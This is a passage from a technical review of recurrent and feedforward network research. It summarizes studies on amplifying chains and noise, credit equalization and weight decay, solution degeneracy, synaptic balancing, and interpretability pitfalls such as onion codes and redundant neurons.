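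Penalizing noise sensitivity makes these directions visible in the participation ratio. The penalty discourages strong amplification, so the signal's size stays more even as it moves from one direction to the next. If each link multiplied the signal by only 1.1, for example, the participation ratio could reach 10.5. In the networks with γ = 0.01, the participation ratio rose with the rank. A low participation ratio can therefore mean either that a network uses few directions or that it amplifies strongly through many.

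The readout direction in the previous section's oblique networks also carried little variance, but those networks soon recovered from a shift along it. In a chain, a shift along a low-variance direction grows as it travels to the output.

### When amplification protects a memory

An older theory implies that amplification improves memory in noisy networks. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* summarizes its main results, from Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008). They measured how much information a linear network's hidden state retains about each past input and summed this over all past inputs. The total is 1 for a network that feeds each neuron back to itself or rotates its state at random, however many neurons it has. In an amplifying chain, it grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

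Suppose a signal of size 1 enters the first link, and noise of variance 1 enters every link at every step. If each link multiplies its activity by g, then after k steps the squared signal is g^(2k) and the accumulated noise has variance 1 + g² + … + g^(2k). With no amplification (g = 1), the ratio of squared signal to noise variance is 1/(k + 1), which keeps falling. With g = 2 the ratio never drops below 0.75, because the signal soon becomes much larger than any new noise. Summing the ratios over N links gives the totals that Ganguli lists in a lecture: a constant for g below 1, about log N for g = 1, and a multiple of N for g above 1. The signal has to enter at the first link, because further along it would meet noise that the earlier links have already amplified.

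The two theories disagree because Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky fix the size of the signal at entry, while Qian and Pehlevan fix the size of the output. The table compares the two cases for a chain of ten links, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 entering every link at every step.

| Chain | Signal at entry | Output | Noise in output | Signal-to-noise ratio | Total squared activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
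| No amplification | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 32 | 10 |
| Doubling, strong input | 1 | 512 | 5.9 | 87 | 350,000 |
| Doubling, output fixed at 1 | 1/512 | 1 | 5.9 | 0.17 | 1.3 |

The doubling chain protects the signal better if the input is strong and a later stage can scale the output down, but it then uses far more activity. If the output has to be 1, the signal starts so small that the noise hides it. Qian and Pehlevan accept that amplification can be the best strategy when the goal is a high signal-to-noise ratio. Their measure suits tasks that penalize the squared error of an output whose size is fixed in advance.

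Goldman studied chains for a different reason. In 2009 most theories assumed that only positive feedback could keep activity going after a stimulus. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* showed that a chain of network states could do so too. Such a chain could add up its inputs perfectly, or reproduce time-varying firing patterns from working-memory experiments, which feedback models do not easily explain. Lim and Goldman later compared how well the two kinds of memory tolerate noise in *Noise Tolerance of Attractor and Feedforward Memory Models*. Chains can outperform attractors in continuous time as well.

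*Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* found that adding feedback to a chain extended its memory beyond the last link while keeping it almost optimal before that point. The networks Qian and Pehlevan optimized also combined a chain with feedback, though their task required recall at only one moment.

### Networks with tanh neurons

Qian and Pehlevan repeated their comparison with networks of 80 tanh neurons, which can hold a few values in separate stable states. The networks had to remember whether the input was +1 or −1, and their output now had to match it throughout a short window. The readout gave every neuron the same weight.

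When the penalty on weights, λ, was large, the networks used low-rank recurrent weights and stored the two values in two stable states. Below a critical value of λ, these stable states disappeared, and the networks instead used high-rank weights and their activity followed a transient path that became large only in the readout window. The readout weighted all neurons equally in both cases, so the change from a loop-like to a chain-like memory did not require the readout to depend on fewer neurons.

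The networks that used less activity again made larger errors when noise disturbed their neurons. The exact bound doesn't hold here, because the output sensitivity multiplied by the state is no longer constant. Even so, the summed squared sensitivity was roughly inversely proportional to the activity cost.

The drifting networks in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly* were more robust to noise than the fixed-point networks, so transient memories are not always more fragile. The drifting networks' memories do not depend on amplifying a small signal. The fragility of transient activity in Qian and Pehlevan's networks therefore probably comes from the amplification, not the changing activity.

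### Flipping a choice in a model of motor cortex

The anterior lateral motor cortex is active while a mouse remembers a cue and waits to respond to the left or right. Two earlier studies examined how this activity produces the choice: *Feedforward amplification in recurrent networks underlies paradoxical neural coding* (Daie, Fontolan and colleagues, 2023) and *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues, 2026). According to Qian and Pehlevan, this work found that a few task-related directions explain much of the variance, while the remaining directions have little variance but disproportionately influence behaviour.

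Qian and Pehlevan tested whether keeping activity low could produce this pattern. They trained networks of 128 neurons with positive firing rates on a version of the task in which a left or right cue is followed by a 1.2-second delay and then a "go" cue to respond. The networks' output had to reproduce the average activity recorded in mice along the direction that distinguishes left from right choices. Training set no targets for activity along other directions. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds for each combination of seven values of λ and three noise levels, for a total of 420.

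The three task directions are the differences in average firing rates between right and left trials during the cue, late in the delay and after the go cue. The late-delay direction is the choice axis. The residual directions are the principal components of the activity perpendicular to all three task directions. Each perturbation shifted the activity once along one direction, positively or negatively, by 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12, at one of three moments early in the delay. This gave 72 tests per direction in each network, counting left and right trials separately.

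A choice counted as flipped if the output, averaged over the last half second, was close to the target for the opposite choice, meaning within a quarter of the distance between the two targets. The flip rate is the fraction of tests in which the choice flipped. It excludes shifts that destroy the memory and leave the output halfway between the targets, and shifts that send the output far past the opposite target. Along the choice axis, about half the shifts push the network further towards the choice it has already made, so even an influential axis may have a flip rate well below 100%.

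As λ fell and activity was penalized more heavily, shifts along some residual directions began to flip choices often. These networks also had high-rank recurrent weights and strong amplification, as the linear theory predicts. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues likewise attribute the influence of residual directions in mice to amplification.

Other tests favoured an intermediate λ. The training targets ended just after the go cue, so Qian and Pehlevan could check whether the networks predicted the rest of the mouse recordings. If activity was penalised too heavily, the output decayed too quickly, and if weights were penalised too heavily, it stayed high. The experimenters also delayed the go cue or left it out. Only networks trained with noise kept the choice stable through the longer wait, as the mice's activity did.

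Training did not require the residual directions to have influence, so their influence is good evidence for the theory. It shows that a moderate pressure to save activity, together with noise, is enough to produce the pattern, but other pressures might produce it too. The comparison with mice is also not fully independent, since the model's input stage comes from Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues and its criterion for flips is similar. Shifts of equal length are also not equally unusual, because a shift of 12 along a direction with little variance takes the network much further outside its normal activity, relative to that variance, than the same shift along the choice axis.

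Qian and Pehlevan studied memory for one variable. They note that remembering a sequence could change the tradeoff between small connections and low activity, because several stored items can interfere with one another. They also leave open how a brain would learn a chain. A simple local rule can keep each connection small, but it is less clear what local rule would build the high-rank amplifying connections that reduce activity.

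### Removing one-way couplings from trained networks

If a trained network relies on a chain, cutting the connections that pass the signal on should break it. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, tried this on networks of tanh neurons. He used the Schur decomposition, which rotates the space so that the directions form an ordered list, where each can influence only itself and the directions before it. (Some come in pairs that influence each other.) The influence of a direction or pair on itself determines the eigenvalues. The remaining entries in the rotated weight matrix are one-way couplings, which a chain needs to pass a signal on and a pure loop doesn't have.

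Dräger ranked the directions from largest to smallest eigenvalue. Those with eigenvalues at least 90% as large as the largest formed a strong group, and the rest formed a weak group. He then made a sustained intervention by setting different sets of one-way couplings to zero and rerunning the network with its original input and readout weights.

In the copy task, the network reads eight symbols, each made of eight values of +1 or −1, and must then reproduce the sequence without further input. Dräger measured accuracy over the first 128 symbols the network generated. The table gives results for a network of 72 neurons whose strong group had 64 directions, as many as there are values to remember.

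| One-way couplings removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Within the weak group | 100% |
| Within the strong group | 87.6% |
| From the weak group to the strong group | about 64% |
| All three sets | 62.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the network depends heavily on the couplings from the weak group to the strong group but can do without those inside the weak group. Dräger constrained the recurrent weights of a second network during training so that it had almost no one-way couplings. This network still copied perfectly after each removal, so the copy task can be done without such couplings, and the first network depends on them only because of the solution it learned.

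The set of couplings that had been harmless did harm in other tasks. Dräger trained three networks of 64 neurons on each of three other tasks. In the first, the flip-flop task, the network remembers the latest pulse on each of three channels. In the second, it generates a sine wave of a given frequency, and in the third, it adds up evidence from whichever source the context makes relevant. In the next table, an error of 1 equals the error from always giving the average correct output.

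| Task | Error of the intact network | Increase without weak-to-strong couplings | Increase without couplings within the weak group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Sine wave | 0.004 | 1.73 | 2.08 |
| Context-dependent evidence | 0.010 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

For the sine wave and the context task, the most damaging removal was the one that had left the copying network unharmed. The size of a group of couplings is also a poor guide to how much damage its removal does. In the sine-wave networks, removing the weak-to-strong couplings did less total damage than removing the couplings within the weak group, but more relative to their share of the weights (21 against 12 on Dräger's measure).

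Dräger did not check how the removed couplings relate to the main directions of activity. He suggests that a network may survive a removal because its task uses few directions and the removed couplings lie outside them. Testing this would require measuring output sensitivity as well as variance, because an amplifying chain depends on couplings that carry almost no activity.

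## How training concentrates or spreads a representation

Dräger's two networks both copied sequences perfectly, one with one-way couplings and one without, so the task alone did not determine which solution a network would use. In feedforward networks that learn modular addition, Sager and colleagues traced a similar difference to how training distributes the learning signal. Depending on this part of training, the networks run the same algorithm on about 154 or about 254 of the 256 neurons in a layer.

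### The same algorithm in 154 or 254 neurons

Each network receives two numbers from 0 to 30 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 31. It has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. The counts in this section are for the first hidden layer. Sager and colleagues trained the networks on 60% of all pairs of numbers and tested them on the rest. With standard training, the networks got every training pair right within 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, but took until somewhere between epochs 1,250 and 1,500 to pass 95% accuracy on the held-out pairs. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

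A network that has generalized represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock with 31 hours, and adds the angles. It does this at several frequencies, so the hand goes round the clock once, twice or more as the number runs from 0 to 30. Sager and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the networks' outputs on the training pairs. The formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly for both the concentrated and the distributed networks. It explained only about half of the variation in the outputs (57% and 42%), so the networks share the part of the computation that produces the right answer, but not every detail of their outputs.

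Standard training leaves about 84 neurons nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average. This concentration forms during the delay between fitting the training pairs and generalizing. The participation ratio of the outgoing weights is 0.997 of its maximum when the networks first fit the training pairs, and it falls to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time they generalize.

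### Equalizing the learning signal

Let g_j be the gradient of the error with respect to neuron j's incoming weights. Its length |g_j| is the neuron's credit, and ḡ is the average credit in the layer. Credit equalization replaces each gradient with

g̃_j = (g_j / |g_j|) × ((1 − β)|g_j| + β ḡ).

The first factor preserves the gradient's direction, and the second moves its length towards the average. Suppose two neurons have credits of 1 and 3. With β = 0, the credits don't change. With β = 0.5, they become 1.5 and 2.5, and with β = 1, both become 2.

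Raising β from 0 to 1 increased the effective count from 154 to 254 neurons. Training error changed by only a few percent, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Most of the effect had appeared by β = 0.25, where the ratio reached 0.93 and no neuron was nearly unused any more. The choice between the two kinds of training also matters only when the layer has more neurons than it needs. With a layer of 32 neurons, networks trained in the two ways used 30 and 31, but with a layer of 2,048 they used 332 and 2,046.

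Sager and colleagues could also spread or concentrate a representation after the network had generalized. When they switched a concentrated network to full equalization, its ratio rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. The reverse change was much slower. A distributed network returned to standard training had dropped to 0.67 after 30,000 epochs and was still falling.

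Unequal credit concentrates the network's representation only if the same neurons keep getting less credit. In one control, Sager and colleagues kept the unequal credits of standard training but randomly reassigned them among the neurons at every step, and the ratio ended at 0.99.

They also analysed a simple linear model in which small initial differences persist. Each unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight of the same size u, so it contributes u² to the output, and the contributions must add up to 1. In ordinary training, every u grows in proportion to its current size. Two units that start at 0.1 and 0.2 keep that ratio and end up contributing 0.2 and 0.8, for an effective count of 1.5. With equalized credit, both grow by the same amount, so they keep their difference and end up contributing 0.43 and 0.57, for an effective count of almost 2. However, the model has no weight decay,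 which is what drives neurons out of use in the trained networks.

### Why neurons fall out of use

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. In the standard networks, this pull is added to the gradient before Adam, a common training algorithm, rescales each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Because of this rescaling, the weights of a neuron with tiny gradients still move in full-sized steps, and the effect of those steps depends on how large the pull is relative to the gradient of the loss.

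Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a decay term of 0.0005. If its gradient is 0.005, the step mostly reduces the task loss. If its gradient is 0.0001, the decay term is five times as large, and Adam turns the sum into a full-size step that mostly shrinks the weight. A neuron therefore stays in use if its gradient is large relative to its decay term. Sager and colleagues tested this condition by scaling the two terms separately for each neuron.

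| Gradient | Weight decay | Effective neurons | Nearly unused neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 155 | 84 |
| Equalized | Unchanged | 254 | 0 |
| Unchanged | Rescaled to give the same ratios as equalization | 254 | 0 |
| Equalized | Rescaled to keep the original ratios | 147 | 92 |

Equalization works through the ratio between the gradient and the decay. Equal gradients have no effect if the decay changes along with them, and adjusting the decay to match unequal gradients prevents the harm they would otherwise do.

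This explains some differences between training algorithms. Lion gives every neuron an update of the same size, but its networks stay concentrated because it normalizes the gradient and the decay together. Nero normalizes each neuron's gradient separately and uses no weight decay, and its networks are distributed, with a ratio of 0.99. Sharing one scaling factor among several neurons does little to spread the representation, because it preserves the inequality within the group. The ratio was 0.99 with a separate factor for each neuron, 0.75 when two neurons shared a factor, 0.70 when four did, and about 0.60 when eight or more did.

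Other terms can take the place of weight decay. If each neuron has a trainable gain, a number that multiplies its input, decay of the gain can also silence the neuron. Adding such gains to the first layer reduced the effective count to about 25 of 256 neurons. Adam's ε, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, also matters when gradients become smaller than ε. In a transformer with 4,096 neurons in the relevant layer, adjusting ε for each neuron raised the ratio from 0.61 to 0.98. When Sager and colleagues equalized the gradients but held each neuron's ratio of gradient to ε fixed, the result was only 0.82. The condition therefore explains only about half of the effect in that case.

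The same mechanism appeared in a language model with 30 million parameters. Adam with this kind of weight decay left 24% of the units in its feedforward layers nearly unused, and balancing each unit's decay against its gradient cut this to 1.3%. AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay outside the rescaling, left 0.9% nearly unused without this balancing. A researcher who finds a concentrated representation should therefore check how weight decay was applied before attributing the concentration to the task.

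### How the measures of spread differ

The count of 254 neurons comes from outgoing weights, which give a more generous figure than measures tied to what the neurons do.

| Measure | Standard training | Equalized credit |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weights | 60% | 99% |
| Outgoing weights times average activity | 34% | 81% |
| Effect of deleting each neuron on the correct answer's score | 42% | 80% |

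All three increase substantially, so equalization spreads the computation as well as the weights. But an effective count of about 205 neurons, calculated from the deletion effects, describes the distributed network better than 254.

The measures disagree more in networks trained with AdamW. Their outgoing weights gave a ratio of 0.91, while the other two measures averaged about 0.4. Sager and colleagues found that 20 to 50 neurons had become active on every input and added a constant to all the outputs. Setting such a neuron to zero greatly changes the score of the correct answer, which makes the network look concentrated. But replacing these neurons' activity with its mean changed test accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. When these neurons and the constant part of every activation were left out, the activity-weighted ratio was 0.88.

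Sager and colleagues estimated how many neurons a network needs, which these ratios do not measure. They repeatedly removed the neuron whose absence raised the training error least and stopped before test accuracy fell below 95%. This left 70 neurons in the standard networks and 155 in the equalized ones. The AdamW networks needed only 77, even though their outgoing weights were nearly as even as those of the equalized networks.

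### What each arrangement gains

Sager and colleagues then deleted neurons from the first hidden layer without retraining. They computed deletion tolerance up to the point where 80% of the neurons were deleted, so their values are not directly comparable with those in the earlier example of one value in a hundred neurons.

| Test | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion tolerance, random order | 0.674 | 0.770 |
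| Deletion tolerance, largest outgoing weights first | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Worst-first deletions before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Neurons removable with accuracy still above 90%, smallest outgoing weights first | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs needed to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |

The distributed networks withstand more damage in the first three tests, even though they start from slightly lower accuracy. Their advantage under random deletion comes from the greater predictability of the loss, since spreading a value over neurons leaves the average loss unchanged. If a score is a sum of positive contributions and each neuron is deleted with probability ρ, the score's standard deviation relative to its mean is

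√(ρ / (1 − ρ)) / √(effective number of neurons).

With half the neurons deleted, the fluctuations are about 10% for the concentrated networks and 7% for the distributed ones, using the effective counts from the deletion effects. Larger fluctuations should cause more mistakes because the correct answer has to score higher than 30 alternatives.

Sager and colleagues got the same tolerance, 0.777, when they left the gradients alone and instead forced the outgoing weights to be almost equal. The tolerance therefore does not depend on credit equalization itself. Dropout trains a network on the kind of damage that the test inflicts, whereas the equalized networks never lost a neuron in training. Even so, dropout did only slightly better, with 0.79 when it switched off 10% of the neurons and 0.82 when it switched off half.

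However, the evenness of the weights does not predict tolerance well across tasks. A standard network that computes the parity of three bits had a ratio of only 0.15 but a tolerance of 0.865, while one that combines permutations of five objects had a ratio of 0.70 and a tolerance of 0.485. Part of this gap arises because a ruined network can still score 50% on parity by guessing, but less than 1% on the permutations.

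The concentrated networks have other advantages, largely because of their unused neurons. They are easier to shrink, and they learn subtraction more than twice as fast as the distributed networks. A new network takes 1,410 epochs to learn subtraction, so learning addition first didn't help the distributed networks. When Sager and colleagues removed the nearly unused neurons from concentrated networks before retraining, learning subtraction took 1,204 epochs instead of 652. The distributed networks took 1,480 in that experiment, so the spare neurons account for about two thirds of the difference. The spare neurons don't help with every new task, since both kinds of network took about 200 epochs to learn to add 7 to the old answer, presumably because that task only requires relabeling the outputs.

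Sager and colleagues state that the robustness advantage applies to deleting neurons. They did not shift the hidden activity along a direction or project a direction out, and a computation spread over 254 neurons could still fail if all of them moved together. In the closest test to these, they removed frequencies from the first layer's incoming weights. Without the four strongest frequencies, accuracy was 44% in standard networks and 73% in equalized ones, which shows that the equalized networks depend less on their leading frequencies. But removing frequencies this way blocks patterns in the input, so we can't infer from it how the network would respond to a disturbance of its hidden activity.

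It is also uncertain how far the results carry over to recurrent networks. The gradient and weight decay compete in the update of each neuron's weights, so they could compete in recurrent networks too. However, a recurrent neuron's gradient sums contributions from many time steps, and its outgoing weights feed back into its own layer, so neurons that look redundant at one step may be needed to sustain the activity later.

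### Shared dynamics, different representations

Studies of recurrent networks have more often examined how much the solutions to a task differ. In an early large survey, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture (one plain and three gated types), the activation function, the number of neurons, the weight decay and the random starting point.

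They first compared the geometry of the hidden states by measuring how well a linear transformation could match one network's activity to another's. The geometry differed systematically between architectures and between tanh and ReLU networks. It was also a poor indicator of what a network had learned. On one task, an untrained network could be more similar to a trained one than two trained networks with different activation functions were to each other.

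The networks' fixed points, the states at which activity does not change, were much more alike. In a task that required remembering three binary values, the typical network had eight stable states, one for each combination, with unstable fixed points between them that steer activity from one stable state to another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew these transitions as a graph for each network and found that the graphs were very similar across architectures. They had to exclude the fewer than 10% of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it was.

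Networks with the same kind of attractor can differ in how concentrated their memory is. In a task that requires adding up one of two noisy inputs, all the architectures tested kept the running total on an approximate line of stable states. Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated the dynamics near this line with a linear system, whose modes are patterns of activity that each grow or fade at their own rate. They then removed the modes one at a time, starting with those that faded fastest. Plain networks needed only one mode to hold the total, while gated networks spread it over many.

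The plain network's mode has two directions. New input enters the memory according to its component along the first, and the stored total appears as activity along the second. In the removal formula, the first direction gives the sensitivity to a shift, and the second gives the activity that projecting out would remove. Projecting out the second direction should therefore erase the total in a plain network. A gated network should lose less from the removal of any one direction, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues removed modes only from the linear approximation and did not damage the networks themselves.

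### What makes solutions more or less alike

Researchers use the term solution degeneracy when networks reach the same accuracy by different means. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 plain tanh networks on four tasks to find out what controls it. They usually trained 50 networks of 128 neurons per setting, and stopped training each network when it reached a common error threshold.

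They measured how the networks differed in three ways. For the dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's next state and compared the rules. For the weights, they compared the recurrent matrices after reordering the neurons to match as well as possible. For behaviour, they made the trials or delays twice as long as in training and measured how much the error varied between networks.

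| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| More neurons | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty for high rank or dense weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Fewer dynamics can solve a more complex task. Huang and colleagues trained networks to compare two stimuli separated by a delay, then required some networks to report the size of the difference as well as its sign. These networks developed additional lines of stable states, and their dynamics became more alike. Harder tasks also moved the weights further from their random starting values, which may be why the final weights differed more between networks.

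Feature learning is how much training reshapes a network's internal activity rather than relying on the random patterns it starts with. Huang and colleagues adjusted it with a single parameter. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike but their behaviour on longer trials more varied, perhaps because the networks fitted the training conditions too closely. They also held this parameter constant when they varied the number of neurons. With ordinary settings, a larger network tends to learn features less, which can cancel or even reverse the effect of size.

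Networks with similar dynamics may not suffer the same damage. The comparison of dynamics ignores rotations of the space of hidden states, so it would treat the single-neuron code and the spread code of the earlier example as the same solution, although they respond very differently to the deletion of a neuron. The comparison of weights would detect the difference because it ignores only the order of the neurons. Harder tasks made dynamics more alike and weights less alike. This could happen if networks ran similar dynamics on different mixtures of neurons, but other differences in the weights could also produce the same result. An experimenter who deletes neurons from one network should repeat the test on several, even if their dynamics look alike.

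The penalty on dense weights pushes many connections to zero. Huang and colleagues show that it makes networks more consistent, but they did not measure damage, so sparsely wired networks could all be robust or all fragile in the same way.

### Balancing a neuron's inputs and outputs

Training can also affect robustness without changing what a network computes. *Synaptic balancing* (Stock, Harvey and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact, mentioned earlier, that scaling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor doesn't change the computation. This is also true in linear networks, but not with tanh, because tanh squeezes large activity more than small activity.

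Noise breaks the equivalence between networks that differ only in how a neuron's weights are scaled. Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with weight 0.25, and neuron 2 excites neuron 1 with weight 4. Noise of 0.1 in neuron 2 then adds 0.4 to neuron 1. Multiplying neuron 2's incoming weights by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 makes both of these weights 1, so the same noise adds only 0.1. The same amount of noise in neuron 1 now adds 0.1 to neuron 2 instead of 0.025, but the sum of the squared weights has fallen from about 16 to 2.

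Stock and colleagues define a network's sensitivity as the average squared response of its dynamics to a small random disturbance. For ReLU neurons, the part that rescaling can change is a sum over connections, in which each connection counts as

(fraction of time the sending neuron is active) × (weight)².

Sensitivity is lowest when each neuron's incoming and outgoing connections have equal totals. To reach this balance, a neuron with a larger incoming total weakens its incoming weights and strengthens its outgoing ones by the same factor, and a neuron with a larger outgoing total does the opposite. These adjustments require no information about the task and do not change the network's noise-free output.

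Qian and Pehlevan's networks kept activity low by using weak signals and amplifying them, which also amplified noise. Balancing does the reverse, making weak signals larger and amplifying them less. It can settle only if every neuron can influence every other through some path. In a pure chain, no path leads back to the first link, so balancing keeps weakening the connections between links while the input and readout weights grow without limit.

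Ordinary training with weight decay brings a network close to balance. Stock and colleagues prove that if training minimizes the task error plus a penalty on the recurrent weights, every neuron's incoming and outgoing penalties end up equal. Otherwise, rescaling could lower the penalty without raising the task error. This balance differs from the most robust one, because weight decay penalizes a connection equally whether the sending neuron is active often or rarely.

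One experiment tested whether balancing a network for robustness still helps after training with weight decay. It used networks of 256 neurons trained this way to add up one of two inputs, depending on context. As more noise was injected into the neurons, the error rose in both the original networks and their balanced copies, but faster in the originals.

Stock and colleagues did not delete neurons, but the effect of a deletion follows from the rescaling. A neuron set to zero sends nothing, whatever the size of its outgoing weights, and the other neurons still compute the same thing up to their scale factors. Deleting any neuron, once or at every step, therefore changes the output by exactly the same amount before and after balancing. Balancing can make a network less sensitive to noise, but it does not change how well the network tolerates deletions, even if the outgoing weights become much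 more even.

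## When an intervention misreads the representation

Weights alone can be a poor guide to damage, so it is safer to intervene on the network's activity, but interventions can also mislead. An intervention may have no effect because the network stores the information in a form the intervention cannot reach. It may also ruin the output because it was too strong for any network to withstand.

### A memory that marks position by size

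In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and repeat them in order. While repeating, each network received its previous output as input. The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace of the hidden state. To find these subspaces, they trained a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced the dimensions for some positions with values from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the right mixture of the two sequences.

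The intervention worked in networks with 512 or more neurons and failed completely in networks with 48 or 64. Medium-sized networks stored pairs of neighbouring symbols in subspaces, but the smallest networks did not.

The smallest networks use the same direction for a symbol at every position and encode its position in how much of that direction they add. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. It is produced by the gates that let new input into the hidden state. In a network of 64 neurons, all the gates close gradually over the sequence, so each symbol enters at a smaller scale than the one before. In a network of 1,024 neurons, different gates close sharply at different positions, so each position has its own set of neurons.

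Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that shows how a network can read such a code. It adds the first symbol at full size, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.16 and so on. If the sequence is A, B, C and the symbols have perpendicular directions, the components along those directions are 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The readout picks the largest, A. When A comes back as input, the network subtracts 1 from A's component, which leaves B as the largest. Removing B in the same way leaves C. The scaling factor has to be below 0.5 so that each symbol outweighs all the later ones together.

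In this toy model, the usual interventions give confusing results. Adding 0.2 along B's direction leaves the first two outputs correct, but the third is B instead of C, because 0.2 of B remains after the subtraction. Adding 0.7 along the same direction makes the first output wrong. The size of the shift determines which position fails, so no direction corresponds to a particular position. Projecting out a symbol's direction removes that symbol wherever it occurs. In the sequence A, C, B, C, projecting out C makes the network output B second. The network then subtracts B at the wrong scale, so the third output is also wrong, even though the intervention did not change the stored B.

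The intervention that works on the small networks replaces one symbol with another at a chosen scale. Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for each symbol and, for each position, a scale that can differ between neurons. To change the symbol at position j, they added the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, multiplied by the scale for j.

| Neurons | Accuracy on the task | Swapping single-symbol subspaces | Swapping symbol-pair subspaces | Onion intervention |
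|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Without the learned scaling, the onion intervention reached only 21% in the 64-neuron networks, so most of its success depends on the scaling.

The search for subspaces can find them in a small network that has them. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training networks that did not receive their own output while repeating, which makes it impossible to remove one symbol at a time. In these networks, swapping symbol-pair subspaces worked 95% of the time with 64 neurons.

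Decoders can miss an onion code too. In the original networks of 64 neurons, a linear classifier that read all positions at once recovered 1% of the sequences, and a nonlinear one recovered 4%. A decoder that subtracted each symbol before reading the next recovered 97%. A researcher who tried only the first two decoders might have concluded that the hidden state did not contain the sequence.

The onion intervention also works on the largest networks, which have separate subspaces, so its success doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention can imitate the larger networks' gates by combining different scales in different neurons. They also point out that onion codes suit recall in a fixed order but don't let a network retrieve an arbitrary item on demand, so it is unclear how common these codes are outside tasks like this one.

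Linear interventions can also fail when the representation is curved. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) found that networks remembering a sequence stored it on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, that was unevenly curved and changed shape as the network retrieved the items. A direction that separates two values at one point on such a surface may not separate them at another point or at another time.

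### Neurons that follow a memory without affecting it

The opposite mistake is to assume that the network uses information because it is easy to find. We saw this with the sentiment neuron and the regression axes for motion and colour. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network's connections can lead to this mistake.

They consider networks whose computation runs on a few latent variables, each a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. A neuron's encoding weight n says how much it contributes to a latent variable, and its embedding weight m says how strongly the latent variable drives it. With one latent variable and N neurons, the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

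W_ij = m_i n_j / N.

A neuron with a large embedding weight and an encoding weight of zero has no outgoing connections, so perturbing it cannot affect the latent variable. Yet its activity follows that variable closely. If the latent variable is 1 or −1 and the neuron's embedding weight is 2, its activity is about 0.96 or −0.96, and anyone recording it could read the stored value perfectly. Dinc and colleagues call such neurons redundant. Likewise, activity in directions perpendicular to all the encoding weights dies away with little or no effect on the latent variables.

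The researchers added 100 redundant neurons to a network that remembers two bits. They then added random connections among all the neurons, about twice as strong as the structured ones, so that the redundant neurons influenced the others. Perturbing the original neurons changed the stored bits, but when the researchers perturbed the redundant neurons, the network quickly returned to its previous state. Presumably the random influences largely cancel in the weighted sum that defines the latent variable. A map of the connections would therefore have been as misleading as the recordings.

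Redundant neurons would also distort the information measures of Gutknecht and colleagues. If 100 redundant neurons all encode the stored value, losing one original neuron destroys no information, so the population's measured vulnerability is close to zero. But the network cannot use those copies to repair its memory, because they send no useful signal back to it.

Dinc and colleagues found few, if any, neurons that tracked the memory without contributing to it in networks trained only to remember three bits. The encoding and embedding weights were strongly correlated across neurons, so a neuron that followed the memory usually also contributed to it. They suggest that a brain region might keep redundant neurons to report its results to other regions. In a small network trained on one task, it is reasonable to suspect that a neuron that tracks the memory also contributes to it. A direction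 found by regression is less reliable, because regression can combine neurons in ways that no connection in the network does.

### Several items in the same few directions

Removing one stored item also damages others when a network holds more items than it has dimensions. *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) shows that a recurrent network can run out of dimensions even with a single input channel, because it has to distinguish inputs that arrived at different times.

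Their networks receive a number at each step and must output it k steps later. In a linear network, the hidden state is

h_t = w_0 x_t + w_1 x_{t−1} + w_2 x_{t−2} + …

where w_s is the direction of an input that arrived s steps ago. Each input moves from w_0 to w_1 and so on, until it reaches w_k and the network outputs it. With a delay of five steps, the network needs six directions. A network of two neurons has to fit them all into a plane, an arrangement that Sharma and colleagues call temporal superposition.

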